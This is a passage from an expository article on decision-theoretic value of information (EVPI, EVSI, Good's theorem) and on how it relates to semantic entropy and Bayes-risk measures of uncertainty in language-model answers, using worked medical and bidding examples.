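In case 1 the user stays home with any of the four illnesses, so both terms and the EVPI are zero. The EVPI is zero whenever one action is best in every possible state, because that action's expected loss already equals the second term. A supporter of the meaning view may be alarmed that any single diagnosis in case 1 is wrong three times out of four, but a wrong diagnosis does no harm to a user who only wants to know whether to stay home.

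EVPI has the same units as the losses, so a user can compare it directly with the loss from a test. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* explains that EVPI is an upper bound on what any survey or investigation is worth. If the only available test were invasive and had a loss of 4, the user in case 2 should refuse it, however accurate it was.

EVPI and entropy also respond differently when the probability of a heart attack changes and the losses stay the same.

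| Probability of a heart attack | Entropy (bits) | Best action now | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | Stay home | 0.97 |
| 3% | 0.19 | Either | 2.91 |
| 5% | 0.29 | Go to hospital | 2.85 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Go to hospital | 1.50 |
| 95% | 0.29 | Go to hospital | 0.15 |

The EVPI is highest at 3%, where the two actions are equally good in expectation and a diagnosis would help most. Entropy is highest at 50%, where the user should go to hospital even without a diagnosis. The 5% and 95% rows have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which outcome each belongs to, but their EVPIs differ by a factor of 19.

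### Imperfect tests

Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives result $e$ with probability $P(e)$, and $p_e$ stands for the user's beliefs after that result, then

$$\mathrm{EVSI}=B(p)-\sum_e P(e)\,B(p_e)$$

Suppose a test in case 2 is right 90% of the time, whichever condition the user has. It is positive for 90% of heart attacks and 10% of strains, so the chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a heart attack after a positive result is 0.045/0.14, or 32.1%. The table gives the results for this test and for one that is right 60% of the time.

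| | 90% test, positive | 90% test, negative | 60% test, positive | 60% test, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 14% | 86% | 41% | 59% |
| Probability of a heart attack afterwards | 32.1% | 0.58% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Expected loss of staying home | 32.1 | 0.58 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Expected loss of going to hospital | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best action | Go | Stay | Go | Go |

With the 90% test, the user goes to hospital after a positive result and stays home after a negative one. The expected loss is 0.14 × 3 + 0.86 × 0.58 = 0.92, so the EVSI is 2.08.

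That average combines very uneven gains and losses. The test spares 85.5% of users a needless trip, which saves each of them 3. But one user in 200 is having a heart attack, tests negative and is sent home, and that person loses 100 instead of 3. The gain of 0.855 × 3 exceeds the loss of 0.005 × 97 by 2.08.

The 60% test has an EVSI of 0. A negative result lowers the probability of a heart attack only to 3.4%, above the 3% threshold, so the user goes to hospital whatever the test shows. But the test lowers the entropy on average from 0.286 to 0.281 bits, so a developer who ranked tests by their effect on entropy would give it a small positive score.

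Entropy can also rise after a single useful result. A positive result on the 90% test raises it from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. The user is much less sure of the diagnosis but has a much stronger reason to go to hospital.

For tests that are equally accurate in both states, the EVSI in case 2 is zero until accuracy reaches about 63%, then rises by 0.077 with each additional percentage point. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this pattern to the economists Radner and Stiglitz, who described it in 1984. The EVSI is zero for less accurate tests because each action is best over a range of beliefs, and evidence that keeps the user's belief within that range doesn't change which action is best.

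Whitmeyer shows that whether a small amount of information has value depends on which evidence the user gets. If the amount is measured by the average fall in entropy, and the user can pick the most useful evidence of each amount, then even a tiny amount has value. In case 2, for example, a test could rule out a heart attack completely for about 7% of users and leave everyone else's probability almost unchanged. It would remove the same 0.0055 bits as the 60% test, but its EVSI would be about 0.22, because those 7% could stay home. So even for a single decision with fixed losses, the number of bits a test removes does not determine its value.

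### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account. On one theory of probability then current, a horse's chance of winning given its jockey's name and its chance given everything known about the race are both correct, and Ayer wanted to know why the second is a better guide to betting. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967, which Torsell sets out step by step. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts.

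The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the best action under present beliefs. After any result $e$, the agent can still choose $a^*$, so the best action at that point has an expected loss no higher than that of $a^*$:

$$B(p_e)\le \sum_s p_e(s)\,\ell(a^*,s)$$

Now average both sides over the possible results. By Bayes' rule the average of the beliefs $p_e$ is the present belief $p$, so the right-hand side becomes the present expected loss of $a^*$, which is $B(p)$. Hence

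$$\sum_e P(e)\,B(p_e)\le B(p)$$

and the EVSI cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when some action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing after a test to setting taxes state by state. A government that wants to maximize total income could impose the single best tax scheme on the whole United States, or it could choose the best scheme for each state. The second plan does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well overall. The states correspond to the possible test results.

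Another proof uses a graph. Put the probability of a heart attack on the horizontal axis and the expected loss on the vertical axis. Staying home is then a line that climbs from 0 to 100, and going to hospital is a flat line at 3. The Bayes risk follows whichever line is lower, so it climbs steeply to the 3% point and then runs flat. A curve made in this way from the lowest of several straight lines can bend downwards but never upwards, which makes it concave. A test replaces the present probability with two or more new ones whose average is the old one. The 90% test turns 5% into either 32.1% or 0.58%, for instance. A straight line between two points on a concave curve never passes above the curve, so the average Bayes risk after the test is at most the Bayes risk before it. (This is Jensen's inequality. With utilities in place of losses, the picture turns upside down and the curve is convex.)

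Frank Ramsey drew a diagram of this kind in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* partly reproduces. Ramsey's proof already covered indirect evidence, meaning evidence that matters only because it changes the probability of what one cares about.

A similar argument shows that the EVSI cannot exceed the EVPI. After any result $e$, a user who also learned the state could choose the best action for that state, so

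$$B(p_e)\ge \sum_s p_e(s)\,\min_a \ell(a,s)$$

Averaging over the results turns the right-hand side into the expected loss with perfect information, so the expected loss after any test is at least as high as after a perfect one. In case 2, no test can bring the expected loss below 0.15.

Good's theorem concerns averages under the agent's own beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that every user benefits. The 90% test misses a heart attack in one user in 200, who would have gone to hospital without the test.

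### What the theorem assumes

The evidence has to require no money and cause no harmful delay. A two-hour wait for a blood test can harm someone who may be having a heart attack, so the expected harm from waiting has to be subtracted from the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether it is still dry, Costello is sure it is because he lit it earlier to check. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a free summary of the novel's plot, but the summary would spoil the novel.

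The agent must also expect to use the evidence well. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from every experiment and then picks the worst action available. Such a person may be better off without the evidence.

Overrating a test can leave a user worse off than not taking it. Suppose the user in case 2 believes a test is 90% accurate when it is 60% accurate. The user stays home after a negative result, although 3.4% of people with that result are having a heart attack. The true expected loss is then 3.23, compared with 3 for going straight to hospital. The user expected the test to reduce the expected loss by 2.08, but it increases it by 0.23.

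*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* identifies the same weakness in machine learning. To compute an EVSI, a system must predict the new data. Developers rarely know the true process that generates the data, so they let the model simulate it. They often also assume a Bayesian update, even if the system will learn differently. Both approximations are likely to get worse as the amount of new data grows. A language model that computes the value of asking a user a question has to predict the user's possible answers, and Good's proof does not guard against poor predictions.

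Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers, so if it points at 53, the observer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" seems twice as likely as "odd", although the number is odd. If the hand points at an even number, "odd" seems twice as likely. Suppose the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the number is odd, or the same for a bet on even. After looking, the observer will always buy the losing bet, so it would have been better not to look.

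The example works only if the observer can't tell exactly what they learned from the glance. Anyone who knew that they had narrowed the position to 52, 53 or 54 could work out that the hand must be at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether people can fail to know what their own evidence is, but Good's proof assumes that they do know.

The theorem also depends on the theory of choice, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that one has taken it. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box, or the closed box plus a visible $1,000. A psychologist has put a million dollars in the closed box only if a test predicted that the person would take that box alone. Before the person chooses, the psychologist offers a free look inside. Evidential theorists know that if they looked, they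 would take both boxes whatever they saw. Looking would therefore be evidence that the closed box is empty, so they refuse.

Schwarz adds a case that is a problem for the rival theory, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. A psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes you would pick without any evidence, so you are sure to get it if you choose that way. Someone then passes you a note that names the winning box with 90% reliability. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected winnings will fall to 90 cents.

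Some agents assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), argue that a good decision theory for such agents may permit them to avoid free evidence but should not require them to. This matters for language models because the share of answers that name a heart attack changes with the sampling temperature, so a range may be the most accurate summary of what the model "believes".

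The theorem is also more general than Good's proof suggests. Skyrms shows that the agent need not learn that a particular statement is true, as long as it trusts the beliefs it will have later. Trust here means, for example, that if the agent supposes it will later give rain a probability of 70%, its present probability of rain on that supposition is also 70%. The theorem therefore covers an agent that only stops to think, as long as it trusts the result in this sense.

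Hypothetical cases about predictors and unmarked clocks hardly matter for someone with chest pain. In that situation, the assumptions most likely to be false are that waiting is harmless and that the system has accurate estimates of how reliable its tests are.

### Missing information and poor choices

In case 2, a user who acts on the most common answer, muscle strain, stays home and has an expected loss of 5 instead of 3. The difference of 2 isn't part of the EVPI, because the user could avoid it without learning anything new, by taking account of the 5% that the system already had.

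The separation is easier to see in terms of regret, which is how much worse an action turned out than the best action for the true state would have.

| Action | Regret if strain | Regret if heart attack | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 97 | 4.85 |
| Go to hospital | 3 | 0 | 2.85 |

The EVPI is the expected regret of the best action, 2.85. Someone who follows the most common answer has an expected regret of 4.85, of which 2.85 comes from missing information and 2 from choosing a worse action. A developer who measured the benefit of a perfect test against that person's behaviour would get 4.85, which wrongly credits the test with the 2 that a better decision rule would have gained without it.

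Good information can also be useless to someone who chooses poorly. After a positive result on the 90% test, the probability of a heart attack is 32.1%, so strain is still the most likely diagnosis. A user who always acts on the most likely diagnosis therefore stays home whatever the result, and the test has no value to them, although it is worth 2.08 to a user who chooses well. A test that is equally accurate for heart attacks and strain would help this user only if its accuracy exceeded 95%, because a positive result would then make a heart attack more likely than not.

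Staying home can serve a person's interests if they want something other than the lowest average loss. Simeone analyses agents who want the best outcome they can guarantee with a chosen probability. These agents need only a set of states that contains the truth with that probability, and they prepare for the worst state in the set. In case 2, if the chosen probability is 95%, the set can contain "muscle strain" alone, and the agent stays home with a guaranteed loss of 0. At 99%, the set has to include a heart attack, and the agent goes to hospital. Simeone calls this agent risk-averse, although at 95% it ignores the risk of a heart attack, which is the one most people would worry about.

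Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, based an argument in health economics on the separation between choosing and learning. Before paying for a new treatment, health systems often asked whether it was significantly better than the old one, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Claxton argued that this test is irrelevant to the choice, and that a health system should adopt whichever treatment has the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference is not significant. It should then decide separately whether the remaining uncertainty justifies paying for more research.

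Suppose the new treatment has an estimated net benefit of £200 per patient over the old one, with a standard error of £250 and a normal distribution. The 95% interval runs from about −£290 to £690 and includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. A health system that waits for significance gives up an expected £200 for every patient it treats with the old treatment in the meantime.

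There is a 21% chance that the new treatment is worse, but the EVPI is only about £30 per patient. (The formula multiplies the standard error by $\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))$, where $z$ is 200/250 and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.) With 10,000 future patients, even a perfect trial would be worth no more than £300,000. With 100,000 patients, the limit would be £3 million, and a £1 million trial might be well worth its cost. The statistical evidence is identical in both cases, so a significance test would give the same result.

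A significance threshold, like a rule that flags any answer with more than 1 bit of semantic entropy, sets a fixed standard of certainty regardless of the consequences of a mistake. Claxton's alternative has had practical influence. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, lists two externally funded pilot studies, applications funded by the Medical Research Council and a National Health Service programme, and a commission to show how the methods could set priorities for comparing treatments in the United States. Health economists have an advantage over chatbot developers because they know which treatments a health system is choosing between.

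### Values that do not add up

The value of a fact depends on what else the user will know. Suppose the user in case 2 can take the 90% test twice, with errors that are independent given the user's condition. If the results disagree, they cancel out and the probability of a heart attack returns to 5%, so the user stays home only after two negative results. The expected loss falls to 0.74, so the two tests together are worth 2.26. One test alone is worth 2.08, so the second adds only 0.18. Adding the two separate values would give 4.16, more than a perfect diagnosis is worth.

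Two facts can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose, as in Howard's paper, that a company is bidding for a building contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions, say), and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, independently of the cost. A bid of $b$ between 0 and 2 wins with probability $1-b/2$ and earns $b-0.5$ on average if it wins, so the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 0.281.

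| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.281 | – |
| Its own cost | 0.292 | 0.010 |
| The lowest rival bid | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| Both | 0.583 | 0.302 |

The two separate values add up to about 0.292, a little less than the 0.302 for both together. A company that knows the rival bid can win whenever it likes by bidding just below it. Knowing its own cost is then more useful, because the company can avoid exactly the contracts that would lose money.

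Because of these interactions, a developer has to rescore the missing facts after each answer from the user. An answer can make a high-scoring fact worthless or a low-scoring one important.

### Looking one step ahead

Recomputing the scores does not help if every question looks worthless on its own. The 60% test in case 2 has an EVSI of 0. If the user takes it twice, again with independent errors, two negative results lower the probability of a heart attack to 2.3%, which is below the 3% threshold, so the user can stay home. This happens 35% of the time and gives the pair of tests an EVSI of 0.25.

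Now suppose each test costs 0.1. A system that plans only one step ahead never orders the first test, because that test alone has a value of 0. A system that plans both steps would order the first test and stop if it came out positive, since the user would then go to hospital whatever the second test showed. It would order 1.59 tests on average, at a cost of 0.159, for a gain of 0.25. If the first test had already come back negative, even the one-step system would order the second, which would then be worth 0.42.

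In some problems, a single answer doesn't help the system choose, but two answers together do. Suppose an assistant has to arrange a meeting between Anna and Ben, in person if they are in the same city and by video otherwise. Each is equally likely to be in London or New York this week, independently of the other. The loss is 1 if the assistant picks the wrong format and 0 otherwise, so without more information its expected loss is 0.5. If it learns that Anna is in London, the chance that Ben is there too is still one half, so the expected loss stays at 0.5. The same is true if it learns only where Ben is. Learning both locations reduces the expected loss to 0.

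Entropy would solve this problem if it measured uncertainty about both locations, because each answer removes one bit. If it measured only uncertainty about whether the two are in the same city, it would fail in the same way as decision value, because neither answer reduces that uncertainty by itself. But an assistant that asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty about the world would also ask irrelevant ones, such as which airline Anna flew with.

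The exact solution is to value whole plans, in which each question can depend on the earlier answers, but the number of plans grows very quickly as questions are added. Ten questions can form 1,023 different sets, and asking all ten allows more than 3.6 million orders, not counting plans that branch. A developer can instead look two or three steps ahead, or value a few promising sets of questions as a block. Either shortcut can miss a longer combination whose first question appears worthless.

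## The view that entropy over meanings is itself a decision measure

Someone who accepts the decision view can still use semantic entropy, because entropy is the expected loss of a forecaster who has to assign a probability to every possible answer. On this third view, the meaning view and the decision view measure the same kind of quantity and differ only in which loss they use.

The idea goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot's *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962). *Changes in Utility as Information* cites that paper to support the general claim that almost any convex function of a person's beliefs gives the value of choosing well in some decision problem. The economists Frankel and Kamenica, in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019), turned this kind of result into a test for any measure of uncertainty.

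### Which measures correspond to a decision

Frankel and Kamenica use the name "cost of uncertainty" for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the cost of uncertainty in at least one decision problem, and their theorem is that a measure is valid if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is zero whenever the state is certain.
- It is concave, which means that its value at the average of two beliefs is never below the average of its values at those beliefs.

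The measure must be zero under certainty because someone who already knows the state gains nothing from learning it. Concavity ensures that evidence cannot raise the measure on average, although a single result can.

Squared entropy fails this condition, even though it ranks beliefs exactly as entropy does. In case 2 (95% muscle strain, 5% heart attack), squared entropy is 0.082. It rises to an average of 0.117 after the test that is right 90% of the time. A developer who valued tests by how much they lowered squared entropy would conclude that a useful test does harm.

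One half of the proof starts from the graph used to prove Good's theorem, where the Bayes risk is concave. The expected loss with perfect information is a straight line on that graph (or a plane, with more than two states). Subtracting it from the Bayes risk leaves a concave function, which is zero at certainty because the two losses are equal there.

The other half starts from a measure and builds a decision problem to fit it. With two states, the measure is an arch over the line from 0 to 1, with height zero at both ends. Each tangent to the arch represents an action. The tangent's height at the left end is the action's loss in one state, and its height at the right end is the loss in the other, so its height above a belief $p$ is the action's expected loss at $p$. Since the arch is concave, no tangent passes below it, and the tangent drawn at $p$ touches it there. The lowest expected loss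 at $p$ is therefore the height of the arch. Someone who knew the state would lose nothing, so this height is also the EVPI.

Frankel and Kamenica do not present this theorem as new. In *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, Feldman had already defined an "uncertainty function" as a nonnegative, continuous, concave function of beliefs.

### A gap at the edges

Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, found that the construction can break down at beliefs that rule a state out. Their counterexample, which they call a snowcone, is a continuous, concave function of beliefs about three outcomes. At some beliefs on the edge of the triangle of possible beliefs, the function rises infinitely steeply moving inwards, so it has no tangent plane there. No set of actions with finite losses can reproduce the function and also contain a best action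 at every belief. They fix this by requiring only that some action comes as close to the function as one likes. The result then holds for every concave function that never drops suddenly at an edge.

They do not mention that Frankel and Kamenica allow infinite losses, which is another way to close the gap. When a belief gives a state zero probability, one can use an action whose loss in that state is infinite without adding anything to the expected loss. The original theorem therefore holds if some mistakes can be infinitely bad, but it needs the repair if all losses must be finite.

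This matters because Shannon entropy is one of the functions affected. It too becomes infinitely steep at certainty, and Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty.

### Entropy from the logarithmic score

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $r_s$ for every answer $s$ and then loses $-\log_2 r_s$ if $s$ is the true one. Giving the truth a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.25 costs 2 bits, and 0 costs an infinite amount. If the forecaster's real beliefs are $p_s$, the expected loss is

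$$-\sum_s p_s\log_2 r_s \;=\; -\sum_s p_s\log_2 p_s \;+\; \sum_s p_s\log_2\frac{p_s}{r_s}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which the forecaster cannot change. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the announced probabilities equal the forecaster's real beliefs. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing those beliefs, and expects to lose exactly the entropy. Anyone who knew the answer would give it a probability of 1 and lose nothing, so the entropy is also the EVPI. Frankel and Kamenica credit this derivation to Kelly (1956).

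In case 2, an honest forecaster announces 95% for a strain and 5% for a heart attack. The forecaster loses 0.07 bits if the user has a strain and 4.32 bits if it is a heart attack, an average of 0.286 bits. A forecaster with the same beliefs who announced 99.9% for a strain would lose almost nothing after a strain but about 10 bits after a heart attack, an average of 0.50 bits.

Semantic entropy is the same calculation with meaning clusters as the states. The forecaster is penalized for failing to predict what the true answer asserts, but not for failing to predict its wording, so the choice of clusters is part of the loss. When Farquhar and colleagues' program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, it in effect penalized the forecaster for not knowing the day.

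Other loss functions give other measures. Under the Brier score, the loss is the sum over all answers of the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true answer and 0 for the rest. The forecaster again minimizes expected loss by announcing the probabilities it actually holds, and that expected loss is $1-\sum_s p_s^2$. This is also the chance that two answers drawn independently from the distribution differ in meaning. If the forecaster must instead name one answer and loses 1 if that answer is wrong, the best choice is the most probable answer, and the expected loss is $1-\max_s p_s$.

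Here are the two symptom cases under the three forecasting losses and under the decision between home and hospital. The EVPI of 2.85 for that decision in case 2 comes from the earlier table of losses.

| Loss | Case 1: four minor illnesses, 25% each | Case 2: 95% strain, 5% heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (entropy, in bits) | 2 | 0.286 |
| Brier score | 0.75 | 0.095 |
| Best guess | 0.75 | 0.05 |
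| Home or hospital (EVPI) | 0 | 2.85 |

The rows have different units, so values can be compared only within a row. Under all three forecasting losses, case 1 is the more uncertain, by a factor of 7 to 15. The hospital decision reverses the order. All four rows are valid measures of uncertainty, and each measures how much somebody loses by not knowing the diagnosis. The forecasting losses treat mistaking a heart attack for a strain as the same kind of error as mistaking a cold for laryngitis.

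The forecasting losses can also rank questions differently from one another when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, they all give the same order, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*. Suppose a model's answers to question A divide 60% to 40% between two meanings, and its answers to question B divide 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% among four. The best guess is more likely to be wrong on A (0.4 against 0.3), but the entropy is higher on B (1.36 bits against 0.97). The Brier score is 0.48 for both.

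### What a single result is worth

Changing the loss also changes which results count as informative. The positive result in case 2 raised the entropy from 0.29 to 0.91 bits, so it seems to carry negative information when information is measured by the fall in entropy. Frankel and Kamenica instead measure a result by how much worse the old choice would do than the new one, judged by the new beliefs. For the logarithmic score, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. It is never negative, and its average over the possible results equals the average fall in entropy.

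| 90% test in case 2 | Positive (14%) | Negative (86%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy (bits) | −0.62 | 0.23 | 0.115 |
| Gain to the forecaster (bits) | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.115 |
| Gain to the user choosing home or hospital | 0 | 2.42 | 2.08 |

The forecaster gains most from a positive result, because 5% was a poor forecast if the real chance is 32%. The user gains nothing from it, having planned to go to hospital anyway. All of the test's value to the user comes from negative results, from which the forecaster gains little. Each kind of gain has to be paired with its own measure of uncertainty. If a developer measured uncertainty by entropy but information by the user's gain, the information gained would not equal the reduction in uncertainty.

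Frankel and Kamenica also show that some natural measures of information, such as the straight-line distance between the old and new beliefs, do not correspond to any decision. By this measure, a partly informative test followed by a conclusive one moves beliefs further in total, on average, than the conclusive test alone, although the person ends up knowing the same thing.

### The yes-or-no decisions inside entropy

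A logarithmic score is an odd thing to lose money by, and it would help to know what ordinary decisions it resembles. Frankel and Kamenica answer this for problems with two states. They show that the cost of uncertainty in any such problem is a weighted sum of the costs in simple yes-or-no decisions, each with a threshold $r$ above which one should act. If acting needlessly has a regret of $r$ and failing to act has a regret of $1-r$, the cost of uncertainty at probability $q$ is

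$$C_r(q)=\begin{cases} q(1-r) & \text{if } q\le r\\ (1-q)\,r & \text{if } q>r\end{cases}$$

The choice between home and hospital is one decision of this kind, with a threshold of 3% and losses 100 times as large. At a 5% chance of a heart attack, the expected loss is 100 × 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85, the same figure as before.

The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight. Entropy gives a threshold $r$ a weight proportional to $1/(r(1-r))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 34 at 3%. An advantage of entropy is that it gives much more weight than the Brier score does to decisions in which a small risk justifies action, as is often the case in medical emergencies. But it gives the same weight to a threshold of 97%, where one should act only if almost sure.

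The weights also grow so fast near 0 and 1 that they add up to infinity. Therefore, no population of users facing such decisions, with stakes of similar size, could have entropy as its average loss from uncertainty. Even if we ignore thresholds below 0.1% and above 99.9%, a third of the remaining weight lies below 1% or above 99%. Entropy is thus a fair summary for a group of users who mostly need to rule something out almost completely or be almost certain of it, as some do, but not for people choosing between two restaurants.

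### Treating the answer as the action

The logarithmic forecaster announces a whole distribution, but a chatbot usually gives the user one answer. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, therefore treat the answer itself as the action. The unknown state is a hypothetical true answer $y$, and the utility of giving answer $y'$ is a score $S(y',y)$ for how similar the two are. The best answer is the candidate with the highest average similarity to the answers the model might have given, and the uncertainty is the Bayes risk that remains:

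$$R=\min_{y'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-S(y',y)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's own distribution over answers. We can add a constant so that a perfect match has a risk of 0.

In the paracetamol example, seven sampled answers meant acetylcysteine, two naloxone and one charcoal. If similarity is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the best answer is acetylcysteine, with a risk of 0.30. If the system gives the user one of its sampled answers at random, the average risk is 0.46. These two risks are the best-guess and Brier measures from before. So treating answers as actions and scoring them by meaning gives measures closely related to semantic entropy. Semantic entropy itself results only if the action is to report a full set of probabilities and the score is logarithmic.

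Wang and Holmes have a good objection to clustering by entailment. Suppose a model is asked ten times whether a whale is a mammal, and it always says yes but gives a different correct reason each time. Hardly any of these answers entail one another, so semantic entropy is as high as if the model were guessing. A score based only on whether two replies give the same answer to the question would put the risk near zero. Semantic entropy can also be too low. If someone asks for a letter in a more formal style, the drafts may all have the same meaning and differ only in style, which is what matters for that request.

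Averaging similarities also needs no clusters, so the result does not depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

The same approach gives a way to check calibration when answers are not simply right or wrong. One groups questions with a similar Bayes risk and compares that risk with the average loss against the reference answers. Wang and Holmes did this with up to 1,000 questions from each of five sets, ten sampled answers per question, and models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o-mini judged whether two answers were consistent. The Bayes risk was generally better calibrated than P(True) or a confidence stated by the model. The exception was TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions. (The comparison somewhat favours the Bayes risk, which was the only method to use the similarity score that also marked the answers.)

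Further training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions hurt its calibration less than earlier work on token probabilities had suggested, again except on TruthfulQA. This is more encouraging than the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who often found models trained this way overconfident.

### The part of the risk that more information would remove

Bayes risk can be high even when the system has no reason to look for more information. A sentence may have ten good translations, and the model's samples will then differ however much information it has. Wang and Holmes estimate the reducible part of the risk by having the model generate further worked examples, adding them to the prompt, and measuring how far the Bayes risk falls on average. This procedure estimates the expected value of sample information (EVSI), with the model itself simulating the evidence.

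They tested it on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, using 500 sentences per language. The system had to choose which sentences to pass from a translator with four example translations in its prompt to a more expensive one with 128. With the two GPT models, choosing by reducible risk consistently beat choosing at random, while choosing by total risk sometimes did not. Reducible risk did better than total risk in more than 75% of resampled data sets for five of the six combinations of model and language.

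The remaining comparison involved Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose gains over random choice were also smaller. Its average calibration error was 0.303, compared with 0.104 and 0.083 for the GPT models, which may well explain the difference. A decision calculation based on bad probabilities isn't necessarily better than a heuristic, and Wang and Holmes say the same about their own measure.

### Giving answers a structure

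Comparing whole texts can still miss what a task requires. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled answer into a form that suits the task, such as a label, list or vector, and then choose a loss for that form. A short formula often gives the best response and its Bayes risk.

| Form of the answer | Loss | Best response | Bayes risk |
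|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 if wrong | The most common label | Share of the samples with any other label |
| A list of items | 1 for each item wrongly included or left out | Every item that appears in at least half the samples | For each item, the smaller of its share in and its share out, added up |
| A vector of length 1 representing the text | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | The average direction | 1 minus the length of the average vector |
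| A set of probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average probabilities | Entropy of the average minus the average entropy |

For summaries, they extract statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and treat the summary as a list of them.

Suppose half of a model's answers contain one list of ten items and half contain another. If the lists share nine items, the Bayes risk is 1. If they share none, it is 10. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how much the lists differ, only on the fact that they do.

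The best response may be one the model never gave. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and each sampled answer names only the Pacific, the Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. If the three answers are equally common, no ocean appears in half the samples, so the best response under this loss is an empty list, which in effect declines to answer.

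Tomov and colleagues tested four open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 20 samples per prompt, on five tasks: single-answer trivia, questions with several answers, summaries, Finnish-to-English translation, and questions with known probabilities over the answers. They scored each uncertainty measure by how much discarding the most uncertain answers improved the quality of the rest. Averaged over the models, the Bayes risk was the best measure on four of the five tasks, ahead of semantic entropy, P(True) and several others. On single-answer trivia, the task for which semantic entropy was designed, the Bayes risk was only competitive.

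The responses improved too, especially on the measure they were built to optimize. For the smaller Gemma model on questions with several answers, the average number of wrongly included or omitted items was 0.729 with the best response, compared with 0.838 for the best of the sampled answers and 0.892 for beam search, a standard way of finding highly probable text. On the F1 score, a different measure of how well two lists match, the scores were 0.576, 0.570 and 0.548, so most of the advantage over the best sampled answer disappeared. One should expect this if the choice of loss matters, and it means a developer who picks the wrong loss may gain very little.

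Tomov and colleagues also prove that the Bayes risk is a lower bound on the average distance between the model's answers and the truth. This holds because the truth is one of the responses the system could have chosen, and the best response has an expected loss no higher than that of the truth. A high Bayes risk therefore guarantees that the model's answers are far from the truth on average, but a low one does not guarantee that they are close, since the model may repeat the same mistake every time.

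### Matching the score to the task

If the choice of loss matters, each measure should perform best on some tasks. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, looked for such tasks using ordinary classifiers instead of language models.

They prove their result for selective prediction, in which a system may refuse its most uncertain cases and a researcher measures the average loss on the rest at every rate of refusal. The earlier the system accepts a case, the more of those averages the case counts in, so the system should accept cases in order of expected loss, lowest first. That expected loss is the uncertainty measure built from the loss that the researcher uses for marking. A system that must refuse either question A or question B above should refuse A if it is marked on getting the answer right, and B if it is marked on the logarithmic score.

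A test on data about forest types confirmed this for all three forecasting losses, and the matching measure had the largest advantage when forecasts were scored by counting wrong labels. Most evaluations of semantic entropy also count wrong answers. If the shares of the clusters were accurate probabilities, the share outside the largest cluster would detect errors at least as well as the entropy. In practice, the entropy can still detect errors better because the shares are not accurate.

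The evidence for two other tasks is experimental. In one, Hofman and colleagues trained an image classifier on one collection of pictures, then compared how well measures of reducible uncertainty under each loss detected pictures from other collections. The logarithmic measure was best in all nine combinations of method and collection, with AUCs from 0.829 to 0.872. The Brier measure was never more than 0.013 behind, while the best-guess measure scored 0.701 to 0.826.

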